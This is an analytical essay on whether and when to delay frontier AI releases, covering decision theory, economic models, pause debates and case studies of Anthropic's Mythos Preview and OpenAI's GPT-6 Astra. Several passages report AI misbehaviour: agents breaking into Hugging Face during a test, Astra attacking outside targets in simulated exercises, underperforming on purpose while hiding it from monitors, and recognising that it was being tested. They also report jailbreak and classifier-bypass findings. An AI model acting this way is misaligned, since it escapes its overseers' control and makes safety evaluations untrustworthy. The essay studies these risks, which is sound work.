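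Since the rules disagree, a decision-maker can pick whichever one supports the choice already made. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that those deciding on a deployment write down how they framed the decision and why they chose that frame. They would also keep a register of what they do not understand and whether it matters, and treat unease as a reason to look for a flaw in the safety argument. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robot maker that wanted an AI agent to write its code. They also devised tests of whether a decision-maker understands the argument, but had not yet given them to anyone. An executive could fill in the forms without learning anything, but signing a statement of which rule applies would make it harder to switch rules halfway through.

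### What waiting is worth

The calculation so far has only two options, release or never release. A company can also wait, and two articles from 1974 showed why waiting can be worth more than it seems. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered developing a wild area, and Claude Henry studied the same problem for irreversible investments in general. People who leave a valley alone now can still flood it next year, but they can't undo the flooding. If they might learn something in the meantime, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, known as option value, which even a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk should count.

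The model in the earlier example has a 5% chance of being harmful. Suppose waiting causes a loss of 1 but gives the company time to run a test that passes every safe model and catches a share *d* of harmful ones. The company releases the model only if it passes.

- A safe model still gains 10, which contributes 0.95 × 10 = 9.5.
- A harmful model gets through the test with probability 1 − *d*, which contributes −0.05 × (1 − *d*) × 100 = −5 + 5*d*.
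- Waiting costs 1.

Waiting is worth 3.5 + 5*d*, compared with 4.5 for releasing at once. Waiting is better if *d* is more than 0.2, so even a poor test that misses three-quarters of harmful models justifies the delay. The option value is 5*d*, which exists only because the company can still change its mind. If it had already promised to release the model whatever the test result, waiting would be worth 3.5 however good the test was.

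If a rival has a 50% chance of causing the same harm anyway whenever the company catches a harmful model and shelves it, catching the model prevents only half as much expected harm. Waiting is then worth 3.5 + 2.5*d*, so *d* must exceed 0.4.

In general, waiting wins when

p × d × (1 − r) × L > c

where p is the chance that the model is harmful, r is the chance that a rival does the damage anyway, L is the loss and c is the cost of waiting. The table shows how far the answer depends on p, which is often the number people know least about.

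| Chance the model is harmful | Value of releasing now | Share the test must catch, no rival | Share the test must catch, with the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | Even a perfect test only breaks even | No test is good enough |
| 2% | 7.8 | More than 50% | Even a perfect test only breaks even |
| 5% | 4.5 | More than 20% | More than 40% |
| 8% | 1.2 | More than 12.5% | More than 25% |

The size of the loss matters just as much. If the company can limit the loss to 20 by switching off a hosted model soon after trouble starts, a 5% chance of harm no longer justifies waiting for any test. Nobody can recall open weights, so releasing them puts the full 100 at stake. A company that would go bankrupt after losing 20 has little financial reason to care about the other 80, so it has an incentive to release the model even when waiting would be better for society.

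The example leaves out a good deal. Real tests also fail safe models, and if the test in the example wrongly stopped 10% of them, *d* would have to exceed 0.39 even without a rival. The company also learns things from a release that it can't learn from any test. Companies can wait more than once, since there is always another test to run. The rival's behavior is probably not fixed either, because a delay may encourage the rival to be careful or to hurry. Finally, the example treats *d* as known, but it is unknown for tests of a model's hidden aims and could well be low. Neel Nanda, who works on reading models' internal computations at Google DeepMind, is optimistic about using such methods to demonstrate misalignment but thinks that a failure to find any "tells us little".

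### What economists derive for AI

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how long a society should run a technology that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society chooses when to switch it off, which ends both the growth and the danger.

Another year of AI is worth having as long as the growth outweighs the risk:

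g > δ × v

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets v at about 6 today. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, then g is greater than δ × v, which is about 6%, so society should start. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose, and society should stop when v reaches 10.

In Jones's model, how long society should run AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a yearly extinction risk of 1%, society should run AI for 40 years if every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. By then people would be about 55 times as rich, but there is a one in three chance that everyone dies before that. If welfare instead has a ceiling, so that even infinite wealth would make people only about a sixth better off than they are now, society should stop after four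 and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4.4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start under either assumption.

These results explain why two reasonable people with the same estimate of the danger can disagree about AI. They don't establish what to do in 2026, because nobody has measured the 10% or the 1%. The model also assumes that the yearly risk is constant, which rules out the main reason people give for a pause, that safety research done during it could lower the risk.

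Jones finds that longer lives affect how much risk is worth taking far more than money does. Extra consumption is worth less and less to people, but extra years of life are the same kind of thing as the years they are risking. By a rough calculation, someone with 40 years left, who would have 80 if AI succeeded, breaks even at a 50% chance of immediate death.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models how quickly the sectors of an economy should adopt a new, more productive technology that may turn out to be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time, and sectors that have switched to the technology may be unable to switch back. In the model, the best path is to adopt slowly at first and speed up as time passes without a disaster. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress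 is a reason to adopt it *more slowly*. A more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong, so it is more valuable to learn about the danger before adopting it.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt a new technology too fast when they don't bear all the damage it causes, and that a rule applied equally to every sector generally can't fix this. A regulator may need to keep the technology out of the riskiest sectors for longer. The case for slow adoption is weaker if society learns mostly from using the technology rather than from waiting. Some early use then serves as an experiment, and it makes sense to run it where mistakes do little damage.

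### When the most optimistic company decides

Both models assume a single planner who chooses for society, but in reality several companies choose separately. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem this creates in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If any one of several actors can take a step that affects everyone, the step happens as soon as the most optimistic of them favors it.

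Suppose a release has a true value of −1, meaning it does harm, and each company's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single company would wrongly think the release beneficial about 16% of the time. If five companies make independent errors, the chance that at least one thinks so is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. No company has to be reckless or selfish for this to happen, because the company that releases is the one that most overestimates the release's value.

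A company can correct for overoptimism by asking what it would believe if it were the only one in favor of deployment. If four competitors with similar models have decided to hold back, their decisions are evidence that its own estimate is too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors in this position share what they know, take a vote, or defer to what the group would decide. However, the correction should be smaller if the companies' errors are correlated, and companies whose staff read the same research probably make many of the same mistakes. Companies may also disagree because their goals differ rather than their beliefs, in which case there is no error for a vote to correct.

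The curse applies to pauses only if a single actor can impose one on the others. In a committee where any member can veto a project, the most pessimistic member decides, and good projects get blocked. But when one AI company pauses, the others can carry on, so a mistaken pause affects everyone else much less.

That leads to the objection, which Anthropic also raises in its safety policy, that a lone pause is useless or worse. The blogger Scott Alexander made the case in *Against SURA*, which stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". According to Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, Alexander wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of the others as they can, then use the lead to make it safer. It is not Alexander's favorite. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's reply that a mutual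 pause including governments comes first, followed by a pause among the most safety-minded companies. The economics writer Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, adds a reason for wanting a lead: safety measures are expensive, and companies can afford them only if they are ahead of the rest. (Mechanize, a company that was hiring software engineers, sponsored the post, though Decker says that this did not affect its views.)

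In the worked example, the objection to a lone pause amounts to the claim that *r* is close to 1. Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answers that the plan is functionally the same as openly trying to dominate because you believe you are the good guys and should get there first. The unilateralist's curse partly supports that answer. If several companies each believe they are the careful one, most of them are wrong, and the one most confident in its own safety work will move fastest.

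Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks the debate has focused on the wrong kind of pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he describes a company that stops its frontier training runs, moves staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if its example doesn't lead others to stop. Because the pause is reversible, the company loses a few months and learns how its rivals respond. Irving argues that a promise to pause *if others do* is harder to obtain than it looks, because companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals intend. His own plan has the same weakness when the company decides whether to resume, since executives would have to judge whether their rivals' half-measures counted as a pause.

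### Irving's argument for pausing now

Irving's essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026), published by TIME on October 3, turns uncertainty itself into a reason to stop. The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems smarter than humans could kill everyone.
2. Researchers still disagree about the basic questions that determine how likely this is.
3. They can't expect to settle those questions until it is too late to change course.
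4. People therefore have to act while the disputes are still open.
5. The right action is to pause AI development now.

For the first step, Irving names four skills an AI system would need, which *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, lists as hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from people, and planning and coordination among many agents. Irving considers these very close to what companies train their models to do. That makes the ability plausible, but a system would also need a reason to use it, and people would have to fail to stop it. Irving agrees that all three conditions matter.

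On the second step, Irving puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50% but claims no precision for it. He uses the figure to express how unsettled the debates are, which is an unreliable way to estimate a probability. If ability, motive and human failure each had an independent 50% chance, and disaster required all three, its chance would be 12.5%. To get to 50%, each would need a probability of about 79%. Irving may have good grounds for probabilities that high, but the existence of a dispute doesn't justify them. The argument doesn't need the 50%, though. In the example at the start of this section, 12.5% is enough for expected value to rule out a release, even though the loss there was far smaller than extinction.

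*Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) supports the third step. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much the planet would warm from carbon dioxide emissions, and scientists took roughly 80 years to reach a rough consensus. Cotra compares science to a court, whose rules have to work for people who distrust each other and so exclude some evidence that would persuade a reasonable individual. If AI moves from today's models to superintelligence in Irving's two to ten years, scientific consensus will probably form too slowly.

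But Arrhenius is famous because he was right. Scientists have also raised alarms that slower work proved wrong, and someone who acted on every early warning would have acted on those too. Cotra sees the value of the slow process. Compared with most people equally worried about AI, she has more sympathy for the view that extinction estimates are too unreliable to guide policy.

The fourth step follows from the first three, provided "act" can mean something modest. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, closed a lecture in November 2026 by saying that whether the probability was 5%, 50% or 90%, the danger was credible enough to prepare for. The blogger James Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, builds on this to defend research into how models work. Such research helps people notice trouble in time if the risk is high, or find out that the risk is low. Henry writes that the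 odds should affect how much to spend on the work, but not its direction.

Whether a pause is worthwhile, by contrast, depends on the odds, because at a low enough risk the benefits lost outweigh the harm avoided. So the fifth step needs two further premises, that the risk is high enough and that people would use the time well. The second is open to question, because if researchers can't settle their disputes before superintelligence exists, it isn't clear why a few more years without it would settle them. Irving can reply that a pause also delays the deadline, and that researchers could make progress in the meantime through mathematical theory and small experiments. For this reply to work, *d* in the example must be well above zero. That is plausible for questions that researchers can study on existing models, but doubtful for questions about how a system behaves once it is smarter than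 the people checking it.

### Whether society slows AI down by itself

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take AI just as seriously but reach a different conclusion. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call it transformative and expect models to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organizations change. An AI model might propose a new drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trials would still take years.

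If Kapoor and colleagues are right, Irving's third step is doubtful, because society would have time to watch what AI does and correct its course after a release, and the deadline would not arrive with the next model. They also observe that some of the AI industry's harshest critics share its executives' belief that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, so these critics concentrate on slowing the models down. Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing down can gain valuable time. They object to people who treat the status quo as a goal in itself, such as those who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

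They would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so one company's restraint can't be the main defense. In the worked example, they assume a high *r* and try to reduce the loss. Cutting the loss from 100 to 20 would also protect people from the rival's model, which waiting can't do.

The two sides also expect different things from the next few years. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. They report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed doesn't refute their view, because it concerned tasks with checkable answers.

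Narayanan and Kapoor's view is most convincing about benefits, because a hospital has to buy a system, train its staff and satisfy its lawyers before any patient gains from it. An attacker has to do none of this. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face before OpenAI had released them. Resilience still helps against attacks, since better-defended computers are harder to break into, but it helps least in the case Irving fears most, where an AI system can persuade, deceive and hack its way around the people and institutions that are supposed to slow it down. A partial pause may not work as a compromise, because Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a middle ground between their view and forecasts of a rapid takeover is hard to find. The two views rest on different pictures of how technology changes the world.

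### What delay costs

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. Gowers calculates that a year's pause would make up for those deaths if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points. Anyone who thinks the danger is 10% and that safety research works could easily expect a pause to achieve this. For anyone who thinks the danger is one in 10,000, no pause could, because the entire risk is only 0.01 percentage points.

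The calculation assumes that a pause will end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that it might not. AI progress depends on huge investments, which depend on momentum, and investors who leave may not return. A pause would then probably bring an AI winter, a long period with little money or progress. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because everyone now alive would eventually die without it.

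In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace finds the fear of stopping AI for too long strange. Grace thinks a society that stopped would probably start again before long, since people don't forget about something so valuable. On this view, stopping too much would do very little harm compared with stopping too little.

Wolajacy's argument against a pause depends on how likely the pause is to become permanent. Suppose going ahead now carries a 20% chance of killing everyone. For the person with 40 years left who would have 80 if AI went well, going ahead is worth 0.8 × 80, or 64 expected years, and never building AI is worth 40. On these numbers, wolajacy is right that never building it is worse. If a pause would cut the risk to 10%, building AI afterward would be worth 72 years. Leaving aside the people who die while they wait, the pause is then better unless it has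 more than a 25% chance of becoming permanent.

Both writers could accept that sum and still disagree, because one puts the chance well above 25% and the other far below it. Past technologies offer some evidence for each view. Several countries abandoned nuclear power for decades after accidents, while biologists who halted some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 allowed most of them again within about two years, under safety rules drawn up during the break. The result also depends on whom the sum counts, which here is only people alive today. For someone who cares equally about all the generations that extinction would prevent, even a long pause is worthwhile if it makes survival slightly more likely. But a permanent halt would deprive those generations too, so whether a pause would end matters even more to someone with this view.

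## Delay and staged release: Mythos Preview and Astra

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because people might use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. The company published a version about a twelfth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, while outside researchers studied how people might misuse the model and how well software could detect its writing. In November, OpenAI published the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. Critics called the delay a publicity stunt. Two computer scientists had released their own model of the same size in August, so OpenAI could not have kept the technology back much longer.

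A company that delays a release usually hopes to learn more about the model, build stronger safeguards or give other people time to prepare. It gains no option value from waiting if it does nothing with the time. Outsiders can check afterward for evidence of progress: new test results, safeguards that attackers tried and failed to break, and fixed software flaws.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

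On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic expected that other developers would soon build models with similar abilities, and that not all of them would be careful about who used their models.

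Anthropic therefore gave the model to defenders first, in a program called Project Glasswing. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it released models of this class widely, and it planned to test them on a less capable model.

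Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangers, expected rivals to match Mythos Preview in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. Anthropic could therefore decide who got these abilities first, but how long everyone else went without them would also depend on its rivals.

Early access also let outsiders check the company's description of the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the simulated network had no active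 defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

### What nine weeks bought

The clearest gain was in safeguards. On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes its new classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set them to be overcautious, but more than 95% of sessions still involved no rerouting. In over 1,000 hours of testing, participants in an outside bounty program found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior, though the AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a brief test. Glasswing partners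 got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

A narrower weakness emerged within three days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models until July 1. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. It then trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. By Anthropic's account, the bypass was minor, and government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were very strong.

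Project Glasswing did less to prepare the makers of open-source software, many of whom are volunteers. In a progress report of May 22, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that it had told them about 530 serious flaws, 75 of which they had patched. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Partners with paid staff did better, such as Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

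The backlog was still large in late summer. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 26,153 that Anthropic said it had found. Anthropic's dashboard gave 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures, but either one is less than 2% of the total. The total includes minor flaws and unchecked reports, so the share of real, serious flaws that had been fixed was probably higher.

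Anthropic therefore released Fable 5 while most of the open-source flaws it had reported were still unpatched. That is defensible if the classifiers work, because an attacker who can't get Fable 5 to write exploits gains little from it. But the classifiers don't restrict other companies' models, which were the reason for hurrying defenders. Anthropic has since kept widening access for defenders, and on October 6 it opened a program in which qualifying security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

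### Was the danger overstated?

Two days after Fable 5 came out, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit for it, since an attacker has to do both. Epoch combined about 15 tests, most of them on exploits, and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Skeptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe. Epoch found that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and others used tests too easy to tell the two models apart.

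The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. In May, the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organizations was 262% above their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had just paid for an enormous search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch thought the model's main advantage at finding flaws was raising fewer false alarms, partly because it could check a suspected flaw by writing an exploit.

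The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the program "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. Epoch's review partly supports him about finding flaws, but not about the danger as a whole. Epoch expected software makers would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks if Mythos Preview's abilities became widely available. That justifies a short restriction, even if Anthropic welcomed the publicity. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reached the same view on the day of the announcement.

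### Model 2

Anthropic has also withheld a stronger model without describing this as a delay. In its August risk report, it disclosed Model 2, which Mowshowitz quotes it as calling "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". The improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains but doesn't intend to release.

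Nothing suggests that Anthropic withheld Model 2 out of fear. The company may have preferred to sell a later model. Keeping Model 2 internal prevents the public from misusing it, but Anthropic's staff use it heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data, and Anthropic expects most of the near-term danger of sabotage to come from these uses. With Mythos Preview, the company had said what would have to change before a wider release, so outsiders could later argue about whether those changes had happened. It set no such condition for Model 2, and the public might never have heard of the model without the risk report.

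### Astra from August 7 to September 3

OpenAI's delay came after models in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face in July. METR, which investigated in August, found that about 700 AI agents had taken part and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI later concluded that its usual safeguards, which it had turned off for the test, would have prevented the break-in. That is reassuring about customers' use of the models, but testing without those safeguards required a different kind of protection.

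OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let each resume once it met stricter rules. Astra had not been involved in the break-in. But after a few days of tests on Astra, OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattack, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the timing of Astra's release was already unclear, so outsiders can't tell how many weeks the precautions added.

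On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. The company had used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. Under the new rules, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

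Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never before paused AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although the incident had shown how urgent they were. OpenAI later connected the two more closely, describing a pause after the incident to harden its training systems.

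OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, 25 days after its first warning, OpenAI judged that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well protected, and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI therefore limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work by defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

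OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited group of organizations would get the model first, with paying users and developers following "in the coming days". According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI started with businesses so they could fix vulnerabilities. If a serious flaw takes about two weeks to patch, as Anthropic found with open-source software, a head start of a few days can't have helped much. The limits on Astra's hacking abilities probably protected more people than the order in which customers got access.

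### What the test figures support

OpenAI's case for release relied heavily on comparisons with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the two figures OpenAI emphasized on September 1, along with others from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute measured the last two.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed hacking requests refused, in tests that try to get around safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
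| Tests in which the model tried to break into forbidden systems | 56% | None |
| Flags for serious misbehavior in 54,218 simulated work tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Simulated work tasks in which its reasoning showed awareness of being tested | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Samples in which it kept to a restriction on how it wrote its reasoning | 48% | 93% |
| Math problems it could solve without written reasoning, by length | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

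Astra behaved better than its predecessor in these tests. It was also more likely to suspect that it was being tested and better able to control what its written reasoning revealed. Both differences make its good behavior harder to interpret.

A refusal rate of 91.5% means that 8.5% of the requests succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would need about eight attempts for an even chance of succeeding, compared with one or two against GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI's released products have further filters that can catch them. According to the system card, its jailbreak tests use prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so those models are expected to score poorly. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol therefore probably exaggerates the improvement.

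OpenAI designed the test of forbidden systems after the Hugging Face break-in. It gave the models very hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting target that they had no permission to attack. Astra left the target alone every time, though even 100 clean tests would be consistent with a failure rate of about 3%. Astra did sometimes fail a somewhat different test, in which the AI Security Institute put it in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. It attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how far this affected its behavior. Still, the results suggest that Astra's restraint depends partly on how clearly it has been told what is forbidden,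 and ordinary customers often won't tell it.

Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. The model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo thought Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence in either direction.

The most important remaining risk concerns monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, lists among the main facts about the launch that Astra's misbehavior is harder to detect from its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to do badly on a coding test and hide that this was deliberate, the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system caught 2.1% of cases. The company concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behavior reliably. This also affects tests of dangerous abilities,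 which measure a model properly only if it tries its best.

OpenAI responds that Astra did this only when instructed to, and that OpenAI's monitors caught every attack on the planted target when they had access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI treats monitoring as a second line of defense and relies mainly on the model's alignment. This position is coherent, but alignment is the property that evaluation awareness makes hardest to test.

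After the launch, OpenAI made the system card more cautious. On September 9, it added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and it clarified how the test with the planted target related to Astra's training. Both points would have helped readers at launch, six days earlier. On September 29, it added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. In less than four weeks, the company had gone from a limited launch to a product in which the model works continuously, leaving little time to learn from each stage before starting the next.

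### The share offering and the rewritten framework

Commercial pressure is an obvious alternative explanation for the timing of Fable 5. On May 22, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos Preview. Six days later it reported "swift progress" and promised a wide release within weeks, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Anthropic released the model 18 days after its May 22 statement and, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026), just over a week after confidentially filing to go public.

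Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Nolan that the company released the model then because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Some evidence supports that. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch. It also accepted safeguards that annoyed paying customers, including rerouting most questions about biology and chemistry. And a company about to sell shares has a strong reason to avoid a disaster. But in April Anthropic had not published a measurable standard, such as how many hours of failed attacks would be enough. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the safeguards improved enough to meet Anthropic's standard or Anthropic relaxed it.

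OpenAI faces a similar suspicion about its rules. It announced on August 18 that it would revise its safety framework, just as a model was reaching the framework's highest level for the first time. It also continued some work on Astra throughout, although it had promised to halt at the Critical level. It could reply that it allowed only work that met the stricter requirements, and that it still judged Astra's release under the existing framework.

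OpenAI also had a good reason to revise the rules. It had rated none of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in as Critical, so a framework that reserved its strictest controls on development for Critical models would not have prevented it. The time to worry will be when OpenAI publishes the new version. If it permits something the old one prohibited, the company should have to explain why the prohibition was wrong, because a rule is hardest to obey just when it starts to apply.

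### Why Anthropic did not pause

Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion from the same summer's events. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevent the kind of misaligned behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. OpenAI had stopped some training to close a particular gap it had found in its monitoring. If Anthropic was right that its own safeguards were sufficient, it had little to gain from doing the same.

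This is hard to accept, because Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk that same month after finding hacking incidents it had missed. It may have fixed the causes by then, but it had good reason to suspect there were others, and a short pause would have given it time to look.

Anthropic's usual objection to pausing alone is much weaker against a two-week pause. It doesn't apply to a pause that everyone joins, and Axios notes the company called for a global one in June. When Anthropic declined to stop, one analyst told Axios the decision would probably help Anthropic reach human-level AI first. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after announcing its pause and said it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models.

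## Political decisions on divided expert advice

A president who doubts a safety report can rarely order another test or question the engineer who wrote it, as a chief executive can. Expert advice reaches the White House through several layers of officials, each of whom shortens it, and the president may have an hour to absorb the result. The experts often disagree, and those who know most about an unreleased AI model usually work for the company that wants to sell it.

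Elected leaders also get more blame for approving something that kills people than for blocking something that would have saved people, because nobody can identify the people who would have been saved. This ought to make politicians too cautious about new technology, but fear of blame can also make them act hastily, because voters can identify the victims of a danger the government failed to stop. In 1976, for example, Gerald Ford's administration tried to vaccinate the entire United States against a flu epidemic that never came.

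### How a possibility became a forecast

In February 1976, a new strain of swine flu killed one recruit at Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey, and made 13 others ill. It was related to the virus that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Health officials looked for the strain elsewhere and found no other case of it spreading between people.

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) describes a March 10 meeting of the government's vaccine advisers at the Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they considered such numbers personal judgments rather than science, so they didn't share them with each other and agreed aloud only that a pandemic was possible.

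Three days later, CDC director David Sencer wrote a memo that called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility" and recommended immunizing 213 million people in three months. On March 15, health secretary David Mathews asked an official how probable an epidemic was, and the official answered "unknown". Later that morning, although there had been no second outbreak, Mathews wrote to the budget director that there was evidence there *will* be a major epidemic, and that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans.

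Mathews had also merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. An adviser who thought each was 2% likely would have put the chance of a repeat of 1918 at one in 2,500, while one who thought each was 20% likely would have put it at one in 25.

Ford wanted to hear from scientists directly, so on March 24 he met a group that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands on whether to go ahead, and every hand went up. He asked for objections and heard none, then offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone who preferred to raise doubts in private. Soon afterward, he announced he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

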